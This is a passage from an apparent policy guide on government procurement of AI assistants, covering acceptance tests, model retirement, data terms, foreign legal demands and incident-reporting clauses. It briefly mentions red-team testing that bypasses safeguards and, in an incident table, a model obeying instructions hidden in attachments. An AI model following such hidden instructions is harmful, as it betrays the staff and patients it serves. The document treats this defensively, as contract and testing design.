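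Some products also choose between several models for each question. If a system records which model handled a request and which sources it searched, the GSA clause requires the contractor to make a summary of those records available to the American agency. A ministry can ask for the same and should look at one summary during the pilot to see what is missing.

For each case, the ministry should record the date, model version, settings, question, answer and both markers' verdicts, so that another official can rerun the case a year later. The record also matters if a supplier disputes a rejection.

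The contract has to state what happens if the assistant passes or fails. If it passes, the ministry accepts it in writing and starts to pay. If it fails, the supplier gets a fixed time to correct it and one retest on fresh cases. If it fails again, the ministry can end the contract without paying. Some IT contracts treat a buyer's silence as acceptance after a set number of days. The ministry should remove that term, because marking 1,800 answers will take longer than most of these periods.

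### Who can run the tests

The ministry's own staff are the best judges of the model's letters and leaflets, but they are poorly placed to plan attacks on it. A national AI safety institute is better at planning attacks than at judging leaflets, and neither Britain's nor Australia's was set up to check those of one health ministry. An institute could still help many ministries at once by reviewing test plans, maintaining a shared collection of attacks and testing the few models that most of them buy.

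Paid evaluators can do the security work within weeks. A ministry hiring one should ask whether the firm also works for the developer, and should keep ownership of the test cases and scoring rules. If the evaluator owns them, the ministry has to go back to the same firm every time the model changes.

The buyer should also be able to run the tests without relying on any one supplier's tools. Zava noticed that OpenAI had scheduled its testing service to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day that Anthropic planned to retire one of its models. A buyer that had used the service to compare models would have had to rebuild its tests just when it needed them. If a buyer keeps its questions, answers and marks in plain files, it can still use them after such changes.

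A government that lacks testers can hire them centrally. In November 2025, India's National e-Governance Division issued a *Request for Empanelment* inviting companies to supply AI specialists at common rates. One of its twelve roles is an AI quality engineer with four to seven years' experience, who designs test plans and repeats tests after changes. Central ministries and state governments can hire from the selected companies without a new tender each time.

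### Thresholds and penalties in the Indian tender

The same tender is a useful example of how to write test thresholds, and of how little effect they may have. Its purpose is to hire people rather than buy a model, but it awards up to 10 of its 100 technical marks for proof that a bidder's earlier AI systems performed well. It gives illustrative thresholds for six kinds of system, three of which are close to what the health ministry wants or may want later.

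| System | Some of the thresholds |
|---|---|
| Document summaries | Word overlap with a reference summary of at least 0.45; factual accuracy of at least 90% |
| Chat assistants | Correct recognition of what the user wants, scored at 0.90 or higher; answers within 1.5 seconds |
| AI agents | At least 85% of tasks completed; recovery from at least 80% of errors |

Word overlap is a poor guide to safety. If a leaflet says "do not take with alcohol" and the summary says "take with alcohol", the summary contains only words from the leaflet, three of the five, in the right order. It scores 0.6 or 0.75, depending on the formula, which is well above the threshold. The factual accuracy figure is more relevant, but the tender doesn't specify the test documents, the languages or who decides what is accurate. Bidders can support their figures with benchmark reports or a client's confirmation, so the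 evidence may be no better than the vendors' test claims that buyers elsewhere struggled to judge.

A bidder can also miss the thresholds and still qualify, because it needs 70 marks and can earn 90 without meeting them. Every qualified bidder that matches the lowest price then joins the panel, so extra marks for performance give it no advantage.

The penalties in the tender concern staffing. A company loses 0.5% of its monthly staff payment for each week it is late in sending people, up to 5%, and also faces deductions for absences, slow replacements and late reports. No penalty applies when a model the staff built gives worse answers than promised.

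The National e-Governance Division's payment rule does more, tying 40% of pay to quarterly deliverables. For each, the company must submit validation or test results and get written approval. If the quality falls short, the division withholds that payment until the company fixes the problem. The division or the ministry can also add service levels when placing an order. A ministry that wanted to make "at most 39 bad letters in 600" binding could add it then, backed by the payments the division can already withhold.

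### When the model changes

A passed test covers only the version of the product that was tested. Developers of hosted models, which run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, keep releasing new versions and switching off old ones. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of its Claude Sonnet model from the previous year on 30 November, and recommended a successor.

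A ministry can first protect itself by buying a fixed version of a model. For example, the name of Anthropic's retiring model ended in 20250929, which identified a specific release. A contract that names such a release is much safer than one for "Claude" or "the latest model". But the reseller can still change its own instructions and filters, and the version is available only until the developer retires it.

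A government can keep a model unchanged for as long as it likes only if the model runs on the government's own computers. The Indian tender provides for this by calling for staff who can run open models on government infrastructure, with tools to try a new version on a few users first, return to the old version and watch for declining quality.

For everyone else, the contract has to provide for notice, early access to the successor model and a right to repeat the tests. The GSA clause and the Australian AI contract template differ on these terms.

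| | GSA clause | Australian template |
|---|---|---|
| Planned replacement | Access to the successor alongside the old model, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | Notice at least 90 days before any change takes effect |
| Strength of the duty | "Reasonable efforts" | "Must" |
| Changes that make the product worse | Notice within seven days of identifying them | Buyer can demand a plan to fix them, then terminate |
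| Buyer's own tests | Automated assessments of the system as deployed | The original acceptance tests again |

The GSA clause requires contractors to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that makes answers more biased or less truthful, reduces performance or weakens the model's safeguards. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. Because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem, agencies may already have been using the worse model for months, and a contractor that never tests its product may never identify a problem at all. The March 2026 draft was stricter and required contractors to notify the government before making material changes, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*.

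The government's right to test the system itself makes up for this. The government can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and Will reported that it can suspend use at any time. The contractor must use best efforts to provide tools and connections for testing the live system.

One of the listed factors is "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what it meant and wanted requirements that contractors could understand. Her objection is practical as well as political, because markers who disagree about what counts as ideological will produce meaningless results, and a supplier can't prepare for a test whose pass mark depends on who holds office. A ministry copying the clause should list only factors it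 has defined.

The clause also accounts for resellers. If another company controls when a model is retired, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and use best efforts to arrange early access. In the Anthropic case, a contractor would have had to tell the agency by 7 October, leaving 54 days for testing.

The Australian template on BuyICT, the government's site for buying technology, covers a wider range of changes. It counts product enhancements, tuning, retraining on new data, upgrades and error corrections as changes. The seller must give 90 days' notice of each one, describing the change, its date and any effect on performance, and the change goes through the same acceptance tests as the original product.

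This is stronger than the GSA clause on paper, but a reseller of a foreign model often can't comply. For a model retiring on 30 November, it would have to notify the buyer by 1 September, which was 29 days before Anthropic announced the retirement. The rule also applies to corrections, so a supplier that found a security hole would have to leave it open for 90 days or break the contract. The ministry should allow urgent fixes immediately, with notice the same day and tests afterwards. For other changes, it should choose a notice period the developer has promised its own customers.

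The template requires the "same" acceptance tests for a changed model, but acceptance testing is one of its optional clauses. If a buyer deletes that clause, the contract still requires the tests to be repeated, even though it no longer includes any original tests.

If a change has already taken effect and the buyer decides that it has materially reduced what the service can do, the buyer can demand a plan to fix the problem. The seller has five days to explain the causes and propose a remedy. If the seller doesn't fix the problem within a period that the buyer has to specify, the buyer can terminate or reduce the order. The clause helps the ministry by leaving the judgement to the buyer, and the ministry's own test results would make that judgement hard to dispute.

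The template's suggested service levels concern outages, and include 99.5% monthly availability and a fix within three hours when most of the service is down. A ministry can add answer quality, for example by requiring the assistant to pass the letters test every quarter, so that the price falls automatically when it fails. However, the template excuses failures caused by events outside the seller's reasonable control. A reseller will argue that a developer's new model is such an event, so the ministry should add a clause saying it is not.

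### Comparing the old version with the new

Zava recommends testing the successor model on the same cases as the current one and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task. He warns that an evaluation window is of little use unless the cases are ready beforehand. Fifteen days is enough to mark a few hundred answers, but not to work out what to ask.

A new model may be no better at the ministry's tasks, even if it beats the old one on every public benchmark. The ministry needs to test each version on about 1,060 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the rate has not changed. With 200 cases per version, it would miss such a rise most of the time.

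The ministry can manage with fewer cases if both versions answer the same questions. Both versions will pass or both will fail many of the cases, and those cases don't help show which version is better. Suppose both fail on 4% of cases, only the old one fails on another 1%, and only the new one fails on another 4%. The totals are still 5% and 8%, but about 430 cases are now enough, since the comparison depends only on the 5% where the results differ. The ministry can use the letters from the acceptance test, since there are 600 of them and it already has the old version's marks. Reading 430 new answers at five minutes each takes one person about a week.

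Products also change without announcement, so it is worth rerunning 100 letters every month. That would usually catch a rise in bad letters from 5% to 15% but mostly miss a rise to 8%, so the larger comparison is still necessary when a new version arrives.

If the successor fails, the ministry has few good choices, because the developer will retire the old version on its own date whatever the contract says. The ministry can ask the reseller to adjust its instructions and filters, or switch to the second-choice product it tested during the tender. Often the cheapest option is to stop using the assistant for the task it failed, such as translation, and keep it for tasks it still does well, such as writing letters.

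### Terms that restrict testing

Security testers try to bypass a model's safeguards, which developers' usage policies commonly forbid customers to do without permission. Automated systems may also suspend an account that sends hundreds of dangerous requests in an afternoon. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, a practice that database companies began decades ago.

The GSA clause takes precedence over such terms, but a ministry that buys through a reseller can't rely on the same wording, because the developer hasn't signed its contract. The ministry should ask whichever company runs the model for a short letter. In it, the company should permit simulated attacks and a stated number of automated requests, promise not to suspend the testers' accounts, and allow the ministry to share its results with other public bodies so that they don't each pay to find the same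 faults.

### What a buyer's tests miss

The 1,800 cases do not test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Testing for such abilities takes specialists and sometimes secret information. Testing by the ministry would also change little, because the developer sells the same model to everyone else in the country, and refusing to buy it for the health service would not make anybody safer. A government that wants to know about these dangers needs an institute that can test the model or an arrangement to see the results of an institute that has tested it.

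Ordinary tests are unreliable when the answers were in the model's training data. A health ministry's website probably carries hundreds of leaflets with official translations, and developers train models on large parts of the public web. An assistant may reproduce a published Māori or Swahili translation almost perfectly and still translate a new leaflet badly. Public benchmark questions have the same weakness, so the test should use unpublished documents or ones written after the model's training ended. Test cases also pass through the supplier's computers, so the ministry should hold some back for the next version and replace those that bidders have seen.

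Staff will also use the assistant for things nobody tested. Six months after launch, they may be asking it to interpret laboratory results or rank patients on a waiting list. The ministry can find out by grading a sample of live answers each month alongside its stored test cases. To do this, its reviewers have to read real questions, some of which will contain patients' details.

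## Contract terms on government data

The ministry's own reviewers will see patients' details when they grade the assistant's live answers, but the reseller, the cloud platform and the developer may also hold copies of the questions. Many countries without an AI statute, including Brazil, India and Kenya, have data protection laws that limit what these companies may do with patients' details. These laws do little to protect a draft budget or a plan to close a hospital, which staff may also paste in, so the ministry has to rely mainly on its contract for those.

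### Five kinds of data

Suppliers' standard terms usually protect "customer data", meaning what the customer puts in and gets out. The health ministry's assistant involves data beyond these inputs and outputs. When a nurse asks it to turn a referral into a letter, the system receives the referral and her instruction, returns the letter, and logs who asked, when, and which model version answered. If the reseller adapted the assistant using 2,000 of the ministry's old letters, somebody also holds those letters and the adapted version. Over time, the supplier builds up a record of how the ministry works, including how many questions each department asks, on what subjects and at what hours.

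| Data | Ownership and permitted use | How long the supplier keeps it | At the end of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and uploaded files | Ministry's; supplier uses them only to answer | Days, or not at all | Supplier deletes its copies |
| Answers | Ministry's, except for other people's material they contain | Days, or not at all | Supplier deletes its copies |
| Logs | Ministry's where they contain text or identify staff; supplier may use the rest for security and billing | Months, without the text | Ministry exports them, then supplier deletes |
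| Data used to adapt the model | Ministry's; no other customer benefits from it | As long as the adapted version is in use | Supplier deletes the examples and the adapted version together |
| Records of use | Supplier may use them for billing and capacity planning, not for marketing | As long as accounting rules require | Supplier keeps only billing totals |

A ministry whose contract says it "owns" its prompts may still have no claim against a company that merely learned from them, because many legal systems do not treat information as property. A list of permitted and forbidden uses protects the ministry better, and the contract should have one for each kind of data.

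The ministry needs to retain records to investigate complaints and comply with archives law, but every copy abroad is a risk. If 5,000 staff ask five questions on each of 250 working days, the assistant handles 6.25 million questions a year. A supplier that deletes them after 30 days would still hold about half a million at any moment. The ministry can keep its own copy and have the supplier keep almost nothing. This would take little storage, since a year's questions and answers come to about 63 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes of text per exchange.

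Data is hardest to get back once a reseller has used it to adapt an assistant. Further training changes the model's parameters, and deleting the 2,000 letters afterwards does not undo those changes. The reseller can instead build a search index, which stores each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Embeddings do not make the text anonymous. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. The deletion clause should therefore name the index and the adapted model as well as the files.

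### What the GSA definitions protect

The GSA clause divides information more finely than most contracts, partly because suppliers objected to the early versions. In the March draft, government data meant everything that went into the system or came out of it. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* lists system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and knowledge bases among the inputs. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* counted logs, metadata, anonymised data and synthetic data among the outputs. But it excluded technical measurements such as processing times and token counts (a token is a word or part of a word), provided they contained no government data or usage context.

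The mention of anonymised data is worth copying because suppliers often reserve the right to use data once they have removed names, and a letter about a rare disease in a small town may still identify the patient.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, some commenters at a listening session in July wanted logs and metadata removed from the definition, and argued that government ownership of outputs drawn from a contractor's own material could discourage investment in AI. PSC also asked GSA to narrow the ownership terms, even after the June draft had confirmed that contractors kept their intellectual property.

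GSA made concessions to suppliers on both points. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final definition of data outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information" as well as "underlying Background Data and third-party proprietary data". The clause still protects the substance of what the model produces for the government.

Background data terms protect the contractor's rights in content, reference materials and other intellectual property that existed before the contract or that the contractor developed independently of it. If the health ministry's reseller owns a glossary of medical terms in Swahili and the assistant uses it to translate a leaflet, the ministry gets the leaflet and the reseller keeps the glossary. The ministry needs a permanent right to keep printing leaflets that contain the reseller's wording. It should also specify that corrections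 by its own translators are government data, because otherwise the reseller may argue that an improved glossary is still its independent work.

The protection for "government usage context" covers records created by the government's use of the model if, singly or in combination, they show how agencies operate or allow a "material" inference about nonpublic plans, workloads or methods. The definition closely follows a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at the July session. Will reported that her questions were whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work that out even if no single record reveals it.

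The last question matters most because a supplier could learn sensitive information from counts of questions alone, without reading the prompts. One nurse's question about measles reveals little, but 400 from one district in a week may point to an outbreak the ministry has not announced. A burst of questions about redundancy pay from the personnel department would interest a trade union or a newspaper.

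The definition's weakness is that the supplier holds the records and will usually be the first to decide whether an inference is "material". Suppliers had asked for a general test instead of a list of examples. A ministry can combine the two by stating that counts by department, subject or hour always qualify and that monthly billing totals never do.

According to Letson and colleagues, GSA's June draft banned contractors from training, fine-tuning "or otherwise improving" a model with government data, from selling the data, and from using it to inform their marketing or strategy. The phrase "or otherwise improving" is important because a developer can learn from data without training its main model on it, for instance by building a filter that detects misuse.

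### Australian and Indian terms on storage and exit

The Australian template and a large tender from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) handle the same matters differently. BIS, India's national standards body, is replacing its website and its finance, laboratory and other systems and adding AI to them. Its *Corrigendum No 2* contains the changes it made to the tender in 2026 after bidders' queries.

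| Issue | GSA clause, June draft | Australian template | BIS tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Government owns inputs and outputs; contractor keeps its model and background data | Table of intellectual property rights; separate clause on AI inputs and outputs | All data remain the bureau's |
| Reuse by supplier | Training and commercial use banned | Clauses on data mining and training data | No retention by third parties |
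| Place | Agreed premises or authorised services | Optional hosting clause | AI services from Indian data centres |
| Exit | Export in open formats; deletion with a written certificate | Clauses on portability, handover and destruction of AI datasets, and return of the buyer's data | Off-the-shelf software must run on any approved cloud |

The Digital Transformation Agency's template has separate clauses on handing over AI datasets, destroying them and returning the buyer's data. The separation is useful because a supplier may hold material made from government records, such as labelled examples, that a duty to "return the buyer's files" might not cover. The clauses on portability and on AI inputs and outputs are also part of the default text, but those on where the data is hosted, backups and the certification of hosting companies are optional.

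BIS, by contrast, made location part of the qualifying conditions. The cloud company, or the data centre behind a rented software service, must be on the electronics and IT ministry's approved list. Bidders and cloud companies must also undertake to obey India's data protection law and accept liability for damages if BIS's data is breached. Such an undertaking lets the buyer claim money itself, whereas the law alone might lead only to a regulator's fine.

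The bureau relaxed its strictest term after the queries. It first required the language models to run in a "fully air-gapped" environment, meaning on computers with no connection to outside networks. The revised term accepts "air-gapped or equivalent" environments, and gives a private section of a commercial cloud as the example, as long as third parties retain nothing.

These are not equivalent, because software settings separate a private section of a cloud from other customers, and the cloud company controls both the settings and the machines. The revised clause still forbids any exposure of data or metadata to an external party and requires upgrades "without any external connectivity". A bidder using a commercial cloud would struggle to meet these terms as written. If the buyer means that the cloud company may hold the data but not read or keep it, the contract should say so.

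### What developers already offer

Developers' standard business terms already meet many of these demands. The published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were broadly similar in late 2025.

| Demand | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| No training on prompts, files or answers | Standard for business products, though not for most consumer accounts |
| Customer owns the answers | Standard, as between customer and developer |
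| Deletion within about 30 days | Common for direct connections to a model, with exceptions for suspected misuse and legal orders; office assistants often keep chats until the customer deletes them |
| No retention at all | On application, for some customers and features |
| Storage in a chosen country | Available in a limited list of countries |
| Processing in a chosen country | Available in fewer countries and for fewer models |
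| No human review of flagged content | On application or by negotiation |
| Control of logs and records of use | By negotiation |
| Signed certificate of deletion, including adapted models | By negotiation |
| Refusal to obey the developer's home government | Not available |

The ministry should copy the developer's standard promises into its contract in full, because developers publish many of them on web pages they can revise, and a contract that only links to a page may change with it. The ministry also has to check which product each promise covers, since a developer may apply different terms to its consumer app and its business service.

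These promises have important exceptions. Developers scan prompts for misuse, and staff or contractors may read what the scanner flags. In 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years. A pharmacist's question about a lethal dose could trigger the scanner, and a reviewer abroad might then read it along with the patient's details. The ministry can ask the developer to switch off human review for its accounts and send the alerts to the ministry's own security team.

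Feedback buttons create a similar gap. Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers excluded their data from training unless they reported feedback or opted in. A nurse who presses "thumbs down" on a bad letter may not realise she has sent it to the developer. The reseller can often remove the button or redirect the feedback to the ministry.

Even the US government did not bar suppliers' staff from its data entirely. The June draft required "eyes off" handling, with automated processing, technical barriers against staff reading government data, and audit logs that did not capture that data. The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security and maintenance access the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, Will reported. An importing government can reasonably ask for the same limit, and add that the ministry must approve each instance of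 support access to its data and that the access expires when the fault is fixed.

It is easy to miss where data is processed. A cloud platform may store the ministry's files in Sydney but send each prompt to whichever data centre has free capacity, and Microsoft sells "global" versions of its hosted models that work this way. Products that choose between several models may also send prompts to another company's systems. When Microsoft added Anthropic's models to its Copilot assistant in September 2025, it told administrators that those models ran outside Microsoft's own systems. A contract should therefore cover storage, processing and backups separately, and require approval before a new company receives any prompts.

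### Storage at home and orders from abroad

When government data is stored inside the country, local courts can order the seizure of the server, officials can visit the building, and governments of countries the data might otherwise pass through have less chance to demand it. The supplier's home government may still be able to obtain the data.

Keeping government data in a Nairobi data centre does not protect it from US legal demands if an American company can retrieve it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communication and computing services under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. Hosted AI assistants very probably count as such services. The Act grew out of a dispute over a 2013 warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin and refused to hand over. An appeals court sided with Microsoft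 in 2016, and Congress passed the Act before the Supreme Court could rule.

In June 2025 a French senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened.

Under the US CLOUD Act, prosecutors need a legal order to obtain data from a provider, and for the content of communications that generally means a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause of a crime. Amazon has stated that since it began counting in 2020, no request has led it to give the US government content that business or government customers store outside the United States. The risk of disclosure is small for leaflets and routine letters, but larger for a ministry whose officials may be under American investigation or one negotiating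 drug prices with American companies. American intelligence agencies also have separate powers that do not depend on suspicion of a crime.

A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order that would make it break another country's law. The Act sets out a procedure for this only where that country has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia had agreements in force by early 2024. A provider serving Kenya or Chile would have to rely on the general reluctance of American courts to make companies break foreign law, which is less certain. Without a local ban on handing over health records, the provider would have no conflict to raise.

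If a supplier is ordered to disclose the ministry's data, the contract can require it to notify the ministry where the law allows, refer the requester to the ministry, challenge orders that conflict with local law, and disclose only the minimum required. Large cloud companies already accept versions of these duties, but no supplier can credibly promise to disobey its own government.

The US government recognised the same problem for its own data. The June draft required contractors to prefer models for which no foreign government could compel disclosure of that data. An American developer can meet this condition for the US government, but it cannot meet an equivalent condition for a government that imports its models.

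Courts can also override deletion promises. In May 2025 an American judge hearing newspapers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order remained in force until late September and covered business customers who connected to OpenAI's models under its standard terms, which provide for deletion after 30 days. Customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected because OpenAI kept no logs of theirs. Short retention therefore protects a foreign ministry better than a clause on resisting court orders.

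### Which promises a ministry can check

Some data terms leave evidence that the ministry can see for itself, but for others the evidence lies almost entirely on the supplier's computers.

| Promise | What the ministry can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Export in a usable format | Run a trial export in the first three months | Very little |
| Storage in the country | Account settings and the address of the service | Backups and remote access by support staff |
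| No access by staff without approval | The access log | That the log is complete |
| Deletion | That the files have gone from its account | Backups and copies held by other companies |
| No marketing use of usage records | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| No training | A planted-data test, which is weak | Nearly everything |

Audit rights can reduce the last column, since an auditor can examine the supplier's systems, but an auditor also sees only a sample.

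The ministry can check whether a developer has trained on its prompts by planting false information that exists nowhere else. Suppose officials invent 20 clinics and write down two possible phone numbers for each. They toss a coin to choose one number per clinic and mention it in dozens of ordinary-looking prompts over several months. When the developer releases a new model, they ask it which of the two numbers belongs to each clinic. A model that was not trained on the prompts would pick the planted number for about ten of the 20 clinics, and would pick it for 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

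If officials run this test on 12 successive models, they have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. They should therefore plant a second set of clinics at the same time as the first, hold it back, and accuse nobody unless the model also exceeds 15 on that set. Even a confirmed result shows only that the data reached the training process. The data might have come through the reseller, a theft or a careless employee who posted the prompts online.

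A score near ten is much weaker evidence that a company did not train on the ministry's letters than a score of 18 is that it did. Models usually do not memorise details that appear only a few times among trillions of words, and developers remove repeated text and personal details before training, so a company could train on every letter the ministry sent and still score ten. The test also cannot detect uses that leave no text behind, such as learning from staff ratings which answers people prefer.

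The no-training promise therefore depends mainly on the developer's incentives. A developer that broke it would risk losing all its business customers for a small amount of text, and many employees would have to know. This makes the promise fairly credible from a large developer with corporate clients, but less credible from a small reseller that wants to build its own medical assistant and has few other sources of clinical letters.

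### Customer-held keys and self-hosting

Encryption can reduce some of the ministry's need to trust the supplier. If the supplier encrypts stored data with its own keys, someone who steals a disk can't read the data, but the supplier can, and a court can order it to hand the data over. Many cloud platforms let customers manage the keys but often store them on the platform's own equipment. BIS required encryption with a dedicated hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, but that requirement does not determine who controls the device. BIS had wanted the cloud company to use other firms' security products, including for encryption, but later allowed it to use its own. The buyer should therefore specify that its own officials hold the keys and can revoke them.

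If the ministry keeps the encryption keys in equipment it runs, the cloud company has to request their use each time it opens a file. Anyone who serves the company with an order for stored files then gets encrypted text that nobody can read without the ministry's help. The US Justice Department has described the CLOUD Act as neutral on encryption, meaning it gives the government no new power to make providers decrypt data. The ministry can also partly verify deletion, because destroying its key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including backups the ministry never knew about.

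But a conventional model cannot answer an encrypted question, so the system has to decrypt the nurse's referral first. During the seconds that processing takes, the text is readable in the computer's memory, and the company could copy it, by choice or under a court order. Customer-held keys therefore protect stored conversations much better than live ones, and they work best alongside zero retention.

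Some newer chips narrow this gap with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory except inside a protected part of the processor. The chip also produces a signed statement of which software it is running, which the ministry's computers can check before sending any data. The ministry still has to trust the chip maker, and it has to inspect the software or pay someone who can. A ministry handling patient records could reasonably ask bidders for this as a scored item, since few resellers will be able to offer it for every model.

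When a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer receives no data to train on, so the ministry doesn't need a promise about training. Officials can verify that no data leaves by blocking the server's outgoing connections and monitoring the network for attempts to make any. Records of use also stay with the ministry.

The benefit depends on who controls the machines. If the ministry runs the same open-weight model on servers rented from an American cloud company, the developer gets no data, but the CLOUD Act still applies to the host. A local hosting company without American ties avoids that, but its engineers could read the prompts. The ministry therefore needs the same terms on access, retention and deletion in that company's contract. If the ministry runs its own servers, it takes on the risks of poor security and dishonest staff. A small ministry may well protect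 its records less effectively than a large cloud company, and it would have to weigh the remote chance of a foreign court order against the more ordinary chance of theft.

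## Requiring suppliers to report incidents

The ministry may never learn of an incident unless someone reports it. A thief who copies patients' letters from a reseller's server leaves the originals in place, and many faults in the model are just as hard to see. Data protection laws often require companies to report leaks of personal data, but a country without an AI statute usually has no law that makes a developer report, for example, that its model tends to drop warnings when it summarises long documents. If the developer said nothing, nurses would go on trusting the summaries. The ministry can create a duty to report in its contract. The clause has to define what counts as an incident, who should look out for one, and how quickly the ministry must be told.

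### What counts as an incident

Older IT contracts tend to treat an incident as a break-in or an outage. An AI assistant can also do harm while every part of the system is working normally, so the ministry needs a longer list. It could reasonably ask for these deadlines:

| Event | Example at the health ministry | Who will probably notice first | First notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security breach | Another customer can open patients' letters | Platform or reseller | 24 hours |
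| Harmful or discriminatory answer | A summary doubles a dose; letters to one district are curter than the rest | A nurse, for the dose; perhaps nobody, for the letters | Same day if it could affect treatment |
| Outage | The assistant is down all morning | Everyone | One hour |
| Newly found dangerous behaviour | The model obeys instructions hidden in attachments | Developer | 72 hours, or 24 if attackers are already using it |
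| Breach of contract | Prompts went to a country the ministry had not approved | Platform or reseller | 72 hours |

A clause that required the supplier to report every wrong answer would be useless. If the system gives 25,000 answers a day, even a 1% failure rate would mean 250 notices a day, and the supplier would soon stop sending them. But if the clause covers only "material" incidents, the supplier decides which incidents are material, and it has an interest in deciding that very few are.

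The ministry can remove much of that discretion by naming facts that either side can check. It could require notice whenever someone accesses ministry data without permission, whenever a wrong answer that could have changed a patient's treatment reaches that patient, and whenever the same fault appears in three or more answers. Where it still needs a general test, it can define a "material" incident by its effect on the ministry. The California Courts use this approach to decide which uses of generative AI a contractor must disclose. Their test is whether a failure could cause major disruption, significantly affect the court's finances, security or reputation, or amount to a material breach of the contract.

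### Who has to notice

The developer is best placed to see a fault that affects all its customers, the platform will usually be the first to see an intrusion, and the reseller hears complaints. None of them is likely to notice that a summary leaves out a warning, because only someone who knows the guideline can tell that anything is missing. The nurse may not notice either, because she had no time to read the guideline and asked for a summary instead.

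Discrimination is even harder to detect, because each letter to a poor district may look polite, and the difference shows only when someone compares a few hundred of them with letters sent elsewhere. The ministry's reviewers can make this comparison with their monthly sample of live answers, but a reseller that keeps no text cannot.

Staff will report more if reporting is easy. GSA's March draft required contractors to provide a way for officials to report "operational concerns without requiring incident classification". This is worth copying, because a nurse shouldn't have to decide whether a strange answer from an AI system meets a legal definition before reporting it. Reports should go first to the ministry, which can then pass on what the supplier needs.

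The ministry can also estimate how many bad summaries its staff miss. In a training session, it could hand out 40 summaries with known errors and count how many the nurses flag. If they flag 12, or 30%, the true number of bad summaries in daily use is probably at least three times the number reported, since people are more alert in an exercise than at the end of a shift.

### How the published clauses compare

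The three national or European clause sets start from quite different ideas of what has gone wrong.

| | GSA clause | Australian template | EU high-risk clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice | A material violation of the clause | Harm, or something that could plausibly lead to harm | Reason to think the system does not conform to the clauses |
| Deadline | 72 hours | Immediately | None in hours; supplier must correct the fault immediately and inform the buyer |
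| What it would miss | A harmful answer that breaks no term | A fault the seller has not heard about | A harmful answer where the buyer left the accuracy annex blank |

The final GSA clause requires contractors to report material violations within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This includes training a model on government data. It would not include an assistant giving a veteran the wrong dose, because the clause requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy, and a model can make mistakes despite those efforts. Contractors must give separate notice within seven days if a change makes answers worse, but this does not cover faults that were there from the start.

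The drafts also required contractors to report security incidents. GSA's March draft required notice within 72 hours of discovering any "confirmed or suspected incident" and daily updates until the contractor had resolved it. It used the definition of an incident in a federal information security law, which includes threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and violations of law or security policy. The June draft kept both requirements for incidents affecting government data, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Both versions deal with information security, so a buyer that copies them still needs another clause for harmful AI answers.

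The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's template has the broadest definitions. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, which includes injury, discrimination, a breach of law and disruption to government services. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A seller that knows of or suspects an incident or hazard must notify the buyer immediately and follow the buyer's reasonable directions. Optional wording adds incorrect or harmful outputs and behaviour that nobody intended or predicted. A ministry should keep that wording so that the two sides don't have to argue about whether a bad answer could "plausibly" have caused harm.

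The reporting duty is weak because it depends on what the seller knows or suspects, and the seller may be a reseller that knows only what has been publicly announced about the model. The template also spreads its notice duties across several clauses. One attack that exposed patients' letters could count as an AI incident, a cyber attack, a security incident and a data breach, each with its own wording. Only the data breach clause sets a deadline for a written report, which is 72 hours unless the buyer changes it. The ministry should state that one notice to one address satisfies all four clauses.

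Under the EU high-risk clauses, a supplier must act when the system does not conform to them, so the duty's value depends on the requirements the buyer writes. In the EU, the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. A government elsewhere that copies the clauses does not get this reporting duty.

The GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement covers incident response but not privacy or cybersecurity, so a data leak and a harmful answer from an AI system may fall under different rules. The coalition also offers a template AI Incident Response Plan, which it lists under cybersecurity. Cybersecurity staff are the right people to handle a break-in, but they may not consider a mistranslated leaflet their responsibility, so a city should name someone else to receive reports of such errors.

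All these clauses concern the system the government has bought, so they would probably not cover an episode like the one at Medicare. A buyer can close part of this gap by requiring the developer to notify it whenever any of the developer's models enters the buyer's systems without permission. Because this condition concerns the buyer's security, it should comply with the rule that tender requirements must relate to the contract.

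### Why the ministry may hear after nine days

The health ministry gets its AI assistant from a reseller, which gets it through a cloud platform from the developer. Suppose that each contract in the chain gives the supplier 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it, and that each company uses the full 72 hours. If the developer discovers on a Monday that its model drops warnings from long documents, the platform finds out on Thursday, the reseller on Sunday, and the ministry on Wednesday of the following week.

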